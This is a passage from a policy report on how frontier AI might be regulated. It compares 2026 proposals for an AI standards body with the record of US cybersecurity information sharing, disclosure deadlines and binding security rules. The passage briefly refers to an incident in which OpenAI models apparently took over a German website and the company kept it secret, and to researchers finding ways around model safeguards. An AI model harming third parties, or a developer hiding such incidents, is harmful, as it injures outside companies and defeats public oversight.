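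Nuclear operators also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, and most utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by helping each other. AI companies also have reason to fear a public backlash after a competitor's accident, but they compete for the same customers and researchers, so a developer would lose much more by letting a rival's engineers inspect its work.

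### The 2026 proposals

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a federally overseen standards body on 14 July. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), it would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped develop. AI companies had complained about the government's ad hoc interventions in June, and a standing body could offer them more certainty.

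By September, OpenAI said it was working with its competitors on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

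| Proposal | Government's role | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Federal oversight; national laboratories help develop tests | Not at first; later, to deploy a model in the United States |
| The plan that Bessent helped develop | The body reports to the SEC, whose exact role is unclear | Undecided, though the plan resembles the voluntary review |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None | No |

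The White House task force has not published its own design. In November its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Its leader, Jay Clayton, knows the self-regulatory model well because he oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published in October, predicted that Clayton would implicitly allow the six companies that signed the White House accord to form a self-regulatory body. The task force would then offer voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needed new enforcement powers.

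### What an AI body would need

A self-regulatory body for AI would need a right to inspect the models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July, points out that developers now grant outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A body with no better access could examine only what its members chose to show it. It would also need a penalty that could deter a rich company, but a developer could escape the penalty by leaving a voluntary body. FINRA avoids this problem because a broker that leaves generally cannot keep serving the public.

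Competitors that discuss delaying model releases might also break antitrust law. Senators sought an antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption for sharing test results would be fairly easy to defend, but one that let the largest companies agree on release dates could also help them keep prices high.

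Testing frontier models would be harder than FINRA's work. According to the July article, there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and a certificate may mean little once a developer changes the model. Unlike FINRA's examinations, the tests could also produce national security secrets. An AI body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies, and it would need a secure way to pass dangerous findings to the government.

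If such a body did write good standards, they could help courts decide what reasonable care means, though courts would not have to accept them. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. The possibility that a court would reject a weak standard would give members a reason not to set theirs too low.

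### Capture and small firms

The most common objection to self-regulation is that companies would write rules that suit themselves. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The Council's July article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

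FINRA's defence against industry control is a board on which public governors outnumber industry representatives. It also has thousands of members, so no single firm can easily control it. A body with six members would be far more vulnerable, because it could lose much of its budget and credibility if one company left. The Council's October article proposes adding banks and healthcare firms that use frontier models, government laboratories and public interest groups. If the body rejected their advice, they could object publicly or complain to a government overseer. That would expose bad decisions, but the overseer would need legal power to reverse them.

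The July article also proposes letting industry pay for shared testing tools while only neutral sources fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". This is a better safeguard than a promise of independence, though someone would have to find the neutral funding every year.

Bessent told the House committee that "regulatory capture" by the large labs would stop innovation. Even a voluntary body could shut out small firms if hospitals and banks began to buy only models it had approved, since a start-up might not be able to afford the tests. FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms, and an AI body could do the same and charge fees according to revenue. Exempting small developers altogether would be riskier, because a small company can release a dangerous model. Shared testing tools would also help if the large companies paid for them and every developer could use them.

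## What voluntary information sharing has achieved in cybersecurity

A standards body, a clearinghouse and a voluntary review all depend on companies sharing what they know. American companies have had organised ways to share data about cyberattacks for more than 25 years, so there is a record of how much they share when no law requires it. Some share with the government, some share with other firms that face the same attackers, and others share because a researcher has found a flaw in their product and will publish it by a certain date, and the results differ a good deal.

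### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Before 2015, fear of lawsuits and antitrust claims led general counsels in almost every sector to caution against sharing threat data, according to Lawfare.

Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator describes an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a malicious website, a way past a security control, or a vulnerability. A defensive measure detects or blocks an attack, as a filter for a known phishing email does. Companies have to remove personal information that has nothing to do with the threat. In return, the U.S. Code gives them several protections:

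- No one can sue a company for sharing or receiving the information in the way the Act sets out.
- Competitors can exchange it for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law.
- The government must withhold it from people who ask for it under public-records laws.
- The company keeps any legal privilege or trade-secret protection it had.
- Regulators cannot use it to punish the company's lawful activities, though they may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules.

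The first protection is narrow. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss a suit brought "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator. The Act probably would not stop a customer from suing a bank for leaving a known flaw unrepaired, because that suit would be about the flaw. A cybersecurity lawyer saw a risk of such suits in reporting flaws to Gold Eagle, the government's AI clearinghouse.

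Where a company sends its report may also matter. The Act makes a channel at the Department of Homeland Security the main way for the government to receive this information, with an exception for companies talking to their own regulators. Gold Eagle belongs to the Treasury. The Act lets the President designate a second agency to run such a channel, but not the Defense Department or the NSA.

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Lawmakers have since revived it through short extensions in spending bills, and the current extension runs out on 11 December 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long renewal has support in both parties. But Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing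 social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They gave AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

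The expiry is a rough test of how much the protections matter. The Congressional Research Service has warned that companies may share less without them. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange threat data. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

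The first lapse in legal protection is a weak test of how much that protection matters, because it lasted about six weeks and companies had good reason to expect a renewal. Still, legal protection seems to matter less to groups that already share information than to firms deciding whether to begin.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The Act also required DHS to build a system for receiving and passing on threat data. DHS's cyber defence agency, CISA, runs this system, which is called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) and is free to use. Participants connect a server to receive indicators from the government automatically, and can send back their own.

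The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reviews the system about every two years. The table combines figures from its reports.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Nearly 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
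| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Even as AIS grew, almost all participants took data without contributing any. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The economic models of sharing predict this free-riding, which occurred while the legal protections were fully in force.

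About half the participants then left in a single year. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the inspector general's office blamed the decline partly on CISA having no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors in its 2024 report. CISA also stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explaining why, but that pause cannot account for the biggest drop, which had already happened by the 2021 count.

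The volume fell because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them in 2022, citing unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a cybersecurity platform that joined that March supplied 89% of the indicators in the public feed and 83% of those in the federal feed. Without it, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million.

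Participants also complained about the quality of the indicators. In the 2020 review, 11 of the 17 that gave their views said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) described false alarms, which may lead a company to block its own customers. Staffing was part of the problem, as CISA had nobody dedicated to AIS in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 its manager was spending a fifth of her time on it. The law firm Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* adds that companies still worried about liability and got little useful information back from the government.

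The problems with AIS do not show that the Act's legal protections failed, because companies can also exchange data directly under the same protections, and nobody counts those exchanges. Some companies receive AIS data through an ISAC or a commercial product. The private participants interviewed for the 2025 report found AIS useful, though only 10 of the 135 that the inspector general approached gave any feedback.

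The volume figures are even harder to interpret. In the early totals, an indicator that went to both federal and private participants was counted twice, and the inspector general could not verify CISA's numbers for 2019 and 2020. Even an exact count would give the address of a server that attackers had abandoned the same weight as one they were about to use. To estimate the harm that AIS prevented, CISA would have to know which indicators led someone to block an attack and what that attack would otherwise have done.

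### Sharing among peers

Banks have a better reputation for sharing information. They founded the Financial Services ISAC in 1999, pay for it through membership fees, and can submit reports to it anonymously. Its analysts add context before sending alerts, which carry a colour code showing how widely recipients may share them.

Voluntary information sharing was most clearly useful in 2012 and 2013, when Iranian hackers flooded the websites of 46 companies, mostly American financial firms, with junk traffic. Banks shared the addresses and traffic patterns they saw in each wave so that the next target could filter them out. The attacks still lasted months and cost the victims tens of millions of dollars.

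Several things make this easier for banks than for AIS participants. The same criminals attack many banks with the same methods, so one bank's report is likely to help another. Banks' security staff also deal with each other repeatedly and learn who contributes. Membership in the ISAC is legally voluntary, but in 2014 the council of federal bank examiners recommended that institutions of every size join, and banks are reluctant to ignore regulators with real power over them.

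The evidence that the ISAC prevents losses is still mostly testimony and cases like this one. Comparing members' losses with those of other banks would not isolate the ISAC's effect, because banks that join probably spend more on security anyway.

Other ISACs have less stable funding. The ISAC for state and local governments offered much of its help free until federal support ended in September 2025, and then began charging for membership. The small towns most likely to drop out because of the cost often have no security staff of their own.

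Smaller groups can do more when they have a definite task. In late 2008 the Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers, eventually millions of them. Each day, infected machines checked a new list of internet addresses for instructions, and researchers learned to predict these lists. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that register internet addresses shared the lists and blocked the addresses before the worm's creators could use them. When the creators expanded the list to 50,000 addresses a day, the group got registries in more than 100 countries to help. The group largely kept the creators from controlling the infected machines, though millions stayed infected.

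The group fighting the Conficker worm could see at once whether a member had done its part, but larger groups need a rule. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires each member to contribute a minimum amount of data, which is the remedy for free-riding that the economic models suggest. A security company can meet that requirement because it collects threat data as part of its business, but a hospital would find it much harder.

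### Disclosure with a deadline

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes it only after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The researcher already has the information, so the maker doesn't have to volunteer it.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) examines whether software makers release patches faster once a flaw is made public. The researchers used records from the CERT Coordination Center, which normally gave software makers 45 days before publishing a flaw, and SecurityFocus, a public database. Some flaws became public while the software's maker was still working on a patch. The researchers estimated the chance that a maker without a patch would release one on a given day, before and after publication, adjusting for differences such as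 the flaw's severity.

Publishing a flaw raised the chance that its maker would release a patch on any given day nearly two and a half times. In a hypothetical example, if that chance is 2% while the flaw is secret, the average wait for a patch is 50 days. If publication raises the chance to 5%, the average wait falls to 20 days.

The estimate is less certain because flaws do not become public at random. If people tended to publish flaws when they knew a patch was nearly ready, publication would look more effective than it was. The result also concerns the effect of publication, not the effect of threatening it. A companion study by Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang (2010) comes closer to measuring the effect of the threat. It found that companies patched faster when other companies' products had the same flaw. One likely reason is that any of them could reveal the flaw by releasing a patch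 first.

Attackers also read published flaws and patches. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on decoy computers and found that a patch for a previously unknown flaw set off a burst of attacks, which then died down. A very short disclosure deadline can therefore hurt users who have no patch or have not installed it. But in a model by Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), a company that sets its own timetable usually takes too long to release a patch, because much of the harm from the delay falls on its customers.

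Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, adopted the best-known deadline in 2014. It gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes it. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, and Microsoft accused it of putting customers at risk. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies about to release a patch.

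Google counted 1,434 flaws that its Project Zero team reported to makers between February 2015 and July 2019. Makers fixed 1,224 of them within 90 days and another 174 in the grace period that followed. Project Zero published the remaining 36, or 2.5%, without a patch. Makers' average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

The compliance rate is far better than anything in the AIS record, but there is no comparison group. Project Zero mostly examines products from large companies that have the resources to patch quickly, and some of them might have become faster without the deadline. Its success also depends on a threat. No law sets the deadline, but if a company ignores it, Project Zero publishes the flaw, and the company cannot prevent this.

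### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 a much larger group of users depended on the private disclosure of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had audited PHP's code with OpenAI and Google models and reported the flaws privately, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) explains that the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

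PHP's maintainers prepared patches to release together with the details of the flaws. The flaws leaked one day before the scheduled date, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that code for exploiting them was already circulating when the patches came out on 21 October.

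The attacks began before the leak. Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches. Either information about the flaw had leaked earlier than anyone noticed, or someone else had found the same flaw. Independent discovery would be more worrying for the future of private disclosure, because if attackers can search the same code with similar models, a flaw may stay secret for much less than 90 days.

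Widespread attack activity began soon after the patches came out (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026), much as the earlier research on decoys would predict. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and other organisations temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Five days after the patches, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers but found no mass exploitation.

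Private reporting helped the maintainers respond to the leak within about a day, because they already had patches when attackers learned where to look. The damage this prevented is hard to estimate, since nobody knows how many attackers would have found the flaws on their own.

Better information sharing can help operators learn that a patch exists, but they still need someone to install it. InfoQ reports that website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had installed. Many servers ran outdated versions.

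*PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the maintainers left a third flaw for a routine release because it needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. Such judgements keep operators from treating every report as an emergency, but AIS participants often lacked the context to make them.

### Which of these the AI arrangements resemble

Most federal arrangements for AI involve sharing information with the government, the form of sharing with the weakest record in cybersecurity. The table lists the closest matches between AI and cybersecurity arrangements.

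| Form of sharing | Main reason to contribute | Closest AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| With the government | Legal protection, goodwill, or pressure from officials | NSA review, CAISSI testing, Gold Eagle, and the task force's planned early-warning system |
| Among peers | The firm receives useful data and wants to keep its place in the group | The Frontier Model Forum, and perhaps the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
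| Backed by a deadline | Someone else will publish | None of the main federal arrangements |

By checking and ranking flaws, Gold Eagle should avoid one of AIS's mistakes, passing on large numbers of indicators with little explanation, but that work needs staff. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts and that NIST now adds context to only some vulnerabilities, which he blamed on staff and budget cuts. CISA has the most experience working with infrastructure companies, but it is missing from the White House's AI task force. Experts warned that the task force could struggle without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

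The NSA review's 30-day limit puts pressure on the government to finish testing, but not on the developer to fix what the testers find. Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline, by contrast, pushes the software maker to finish a repair.

Sharing among AI developers looks more promising in one respect, because there are so few of them that one that never contributed would be easy to spot. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. But these companies compete more directly over security-related information than banks do, since a report about a dangerous new capability can show rivals how far the company that wrote it has got.

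AI companies may also need clearer legal protection. The 2015 Act does not mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions already cover much of what they would want to share, but he wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks.

A disclosure deadline could work for some AI flaws. An outside researcher who found a way around a closed model's safeguards could give the developer 90 days, or fewer, to fix the flaw before publishing it. Publishing a flaw in an open-weight model would put less useful pressure on the developer, because nobody can repair the copies already in circulation and the details would help people misuse them.

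Outside researchers also cannot set a deadline for a problem they have not found, so none could have set one for the German website takeover while OpenAI was keeping it secret.

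## What binding cybersecurity rules have achieved

A law can require companies to report or fix security problems that only they know about. Critics of mandates expect companies to respond with more paperwork and little extra security. American lawmakers and agencies have imposed binding cybersecurity rules since the early 2000s, on organisations from retailers to gas pipeline operators, so there is some evidence on whether the critics are right, though its quality varies. Researchers learn most from rules that bind some organisations but not similar ones, and state breach-notification laws and a federal order on patching come closest to this.

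### Laws that make companies tell customers

Every state now requires companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. California passed its law in 2002, and Alabama and South Dakota passed the last two in 2018, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023). Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare states that had a law with those that didn't yet.

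Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, did this with the complaints that victims of identity theft sent to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They counted each state's complaints for every six months, which gave them 800 observations, and fitted a model of roughly this form:

complaints = *β* × (1 if the state's law is in force, otherwise 0) + state effect + period effect + controls

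The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect for national trends. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. *β* measures how complaints changed in a state after its law took effect, compared with other states at the same time. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

Romanosky and colleagues checked whether the states with the worst identity theft had passed laws sooner, which would make the comparison misleading, and did not find that pattern. Chance seems to have played a large part in the timing. A sponsor of California's law listed a spelling error and a page-three news story among the reasons it passed.

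The data also rely on victims' own reports, and in one survey 56% of victims did not know how the thief had got their details. The complaints don't separate thefts that began with a breach from the rest, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the laws did not affect other kinds of identity theft. The effect is also small. If breaches cause 35% of identity theft, the top of the estimated range, a 6.1% cut in those thefts reduces the total by about 2%. An earlier draft found no statistically significant effect, according to the blog post *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008). Many of the laws were only a year or two old at that point, so the later result is more credible, but it is not strong evidence.

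A notification law can prompt customers to cancel their cards after a theft, and it can lead companies to spend more on security to avoid having to send notices. Romanosky and colleagues could not separate these two effects. For frontier AI, only the second would matter much, because people who learn that thieves have copied a model's weights cannot protect themselves with a step like cancelling a card.

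Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether disclosing a breach drives customers away, which is one reason companies might fear disclosure. In September 2014 the public learned that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, a chain of home improvement stores. The researchers compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 stores farther from one, because angry customers could switch more easily if a Lowe's was nearby. They found no sign that customers left. Their sales estimate is weak evidence, because its margin of error includes a drop of about 16%. Their estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a drop of more than about 5% unlikely.

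The data cover only Home Depot and stop eleven weeks after news of the breach. The sales figures also leave out the settlements the company later paid. Still, the result weakens the usual explanation of why notification laws should work. Managers may respond to notification laws anyway. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) cites American research suggesting that organisations paid more attention to security once they had a duty to notify.

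Disclosure has had clearer effects where customers can compare businesses. Romanosky and colleagues describe research on restaurants, which became cleaner and made fewer people ill after officials published their hygiene scores. Breach letters don't give customers a similar score for comparing companies.

The laws also differ from one another, so the 6% average could combine laws that work well with laws that do nothing. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, points out that some require a report to regulators as well as to customers, and that they vary in who can enforce them and in how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone.

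### Deadlines for fixing known flaws

In November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which required federal civilian agencies to fix each flaw on a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, by a deadline. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers are already using it and a remedy exists. The deadlines ranged from one week to six months, and from early 2022 most were three weeks. Companies, states and cities can read the same list, but the directive does not bind them.

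Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, compared federal agencies with other organisations using the security company Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations. Agencies fixed a 63% larger share of the listed flaws on time, a gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations 34.2%, so agencies still missed the deadline nearly half the time.

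CISA's own figures support the same conclusion. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, report that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at the agencies under the directive and by 31% at the state, local and infrastructure organisations that had signed up for CISA's free scanning. If both groups had begun with 100 such flaws, the agencies would have ended with 28 and the others with 69. If the agencies would otherwise have improved only as much as the others, the directive removed 41 of the 69 flaws that would have remained, or about 59%.

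That probably gives the directive too much credit. Federal agencies are large, and Edwards found that larger organisations patch faster whether or not they are required to. His scans also covered only about a fifth of the catalogue, because they could not detect flaws deep inside a network. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), a review of research on patching, noted that little data existed on the effects of federal mandates of this kind. But two data sets, one of them from outside the government, show a large gap in the same direction.

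The gain is more striking because the directive was not, strictly speaking, fully binding. It required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise them for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

Other orders without penalties have gone much worse. In December 2024 CISA told agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline, and 78 had still not complied in February 2026. Some had not turned on multi-factor authentication. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives.

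CISA had no more power to enforce patching than to enforce the cloud order, so enforcement cannot fully explain the difference in results, and the tasks themselves also differed. Each listed flaw comes with a fix and a deadline, and CISA can often see from outside whether the flaw is still there. The cloud order required many changes at once, and the inspector general counted an agency as non-compliant if it had missed any of them, which makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was.

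### How fast a mandate can change

Directive 22-01 lasted four and a half years, much longer than the 48 hours within which Cairncross predicted a regulatory regime would be obsolete. CISA did not have to rewrite the directive when attackers changed their methods, because the duty to fix every flaw on the list stayed the same while CISA added about 17 a month.

The deadlines did go out of date, and CISA (2026) replaced the directive on 10 June, warning that AI might shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. The new directive, 26-04, sorts flaws by whether the system faces the public, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) reports that agencies have three days, weekends included, to fix the riskiest flaws, and 14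 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to fix the others. In some cases agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch.

Short deadlines were already in use by October. In *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, DiMolfetta (2026) described an order that gave agencies until 29 October to address the flaws, eight days after the emergency patches came out.

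According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), the most consequential detail of the new directive is when an agency's deadline starts running. It can start when the agency finds a flaw on its own network. That works only because CISA already receives automatic reports of the flaws on agencies' systems, and any agency that can't send them has to file by hand every two weeks. Without those reports, an agency could delay the deadline by not disclosing what it had found.

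The paper also points out that the directive now leaves some known flaws in government systems without a repair deadline. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but the number of known flaws that nobody has to fix is growing, and attackers with better models may find ways to exploit them.

Patching has slowed outside the government. Verizon's annual data breach study found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws listed in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to the security company Tenable. The median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days (Heaton, 2026, *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*). Everyone can read the catalogue for free, so information about what to fix first is evidently not enough by itself.

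### Pipelines before and after Colonial

Mandates replaced voluntary guidance on pipeline security after a disaster. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport screening, had the power to regulate pipelines but relied on guidelines and voluntary reviews, and it had few staff even for those. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2018 that the TSA's pipeline branch had shrunk to one employee in 2014 before growing again.

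In late April 2021 criminals broke into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. They used the password to an old remote-access account that lacked multi-factor authentication. On 7 May they launched a ransomware attack, and the company shut the pipeline for several days and paid them about $4.4 million. Before the attack, Colonial had put off a voluntary TSA review of its security.

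Within three weeks of the shutdown, the TSA ordered the most important pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours. A second order in July required them to install specific protections. Operators complained that some of these did not suit the computers that run pumps and valves, which they can't restart or update as freely as office machines. In 2022 the TSA rewrote the second order to specify results, such as keeping a break-in on the office network from spreading to the pipeline. Each operator can now propose its own plan for achieving them, which it must follow once the TSA approves it. The TSA also extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

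No published figures show whether operators have suffered fewer or milder attacks since then. The orders did make operators take steps that some had not taken voluntarily. But Colonial's managers thought the old account was no longer in use, and a company can't add multifactor authentication to an account it has forgotten. In 2023 the Homeland Security inspector general concluded that the TSA needed to track more carefully whether operators had carried out the orders.

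The case is better evidence of how quickly a regulator can act. The TSA imposed rules within weeks and corrected them within about a year. It could move that fast because Congress had let it issue emergency security directives without the usual public consultation. The lack of consultation also explains why the first version fitted the industry badly.

### The electricity grid and its auditors

Mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid are older and stricter. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a self-regulatory organisation, writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The commission approved the first cybersecurity standards in 2008. Auditors visit the operators most important to the grid about every three years, and the law set the maximum fine at $1 million a day for each violation.

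The early standards left a large gap because they covered only "critical assets" and let each utility decide which of its assets were critical. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer wrote to the industry that only 29% of power plant owners and operators had identified at least one. Some of the others may have had good reasons, but a company that identified no critical assets also avoided most of the compliance work. NERC later replaced the companies' own judgement with fixed criteria, such as plant size, and utilities have had to follow them since 2016.

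The largest penalty came in 2019, when a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations, including poor control over access to sensitive systems. A decade after the first standards, the regulator had clearly not secured full compliance, but without auditors most of those violations might have stayed hidden. Staff of the federal commission also audit some utilities, and have generally found that most of the protections they examined met the standards.

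It is harder to tell whether the standards have prevented attacks. Hackers very rarely cause blackouts anywhere, so there are almost no cases to count, and the rules covered nearly all the large operators at once, so there is no similar group to compare them with.

The grid rules also show that a deadline can become outdated. A utility has 35 days to check whether a new patch applies to its equipment, and another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing the risk. Power station operators have reason to test patches carefully, but 70 days looks very long beside the three days that CISA now allows federal agencies. NERC wrote its timetable into the standard itself, so changing it takes a formal industry vote and federal approval.

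### Reporting to investors and to the government

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. This gives companies a good deal of control over when the deadline starts, although the SEC told them not to delay the decision unreasonably.

So many companies used the new form for incidents they had not found to be material that in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report those elsewhere, so that investors could tell which incidents mattered. Criminals also found a use for the rule. In November 2023, before it took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to disclose the attack.

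There is no good evidence yet that the rule has improved security. It relies on investors to punish companies with weak security, and earlier research gives little reason to expect a strong reaction. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered.

Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), companies will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The law keeps these reports confidential and bars regulators from punishing a company based on its report alone. Nobody can sue a company for filing a report, but CISA can subpoena a company that fails to file one. CIRCIA therefore combines mandatory reporting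 with the legal protection that supporters of voluntary sharing ask for.

More than four and a half years after Congress passed CIRCIA, its reporting duty has not begun, so nobody can judge the results. Companies still report under the law only if they choose to. CISA missed Congress's deadline for the final rule, then sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, according to the email security company Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still there on 10 November, when CISA added more technical detail to its voluntary reporting form (Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

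Part of the delay concerns duplicate reporting. A utility can owe reports on one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) explains. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements at 22 agencies. A breach of personal data can add notices to several state attorneys general. A company's security staff have to handle these reports while they are trying to remove the intruder. Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

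CIRCIA might not cover the AI incidents that worry lawmakers most. CISA's 2024 proposal would have applied to about 316,000 organisations, probably including the largest AI developers, but it covered incidents that a company itself suffers. Hugging Face might have had to report the July break-in if the company was large enough to qualify. Whether OpenAI had to report would have depended on the harm to its own systems, not on what its models did to another company's.

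### Voluntary schemes that approach a mandate

A government can also make security a condition of doing business with it. Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate, launched in 2014, covers five basic protections, including firewalls, control over user accounts and prompt patching. Certification is generally voluntary, but since October 2014 suppliers have needed it for many central government contracts, especially those that involve personal data.

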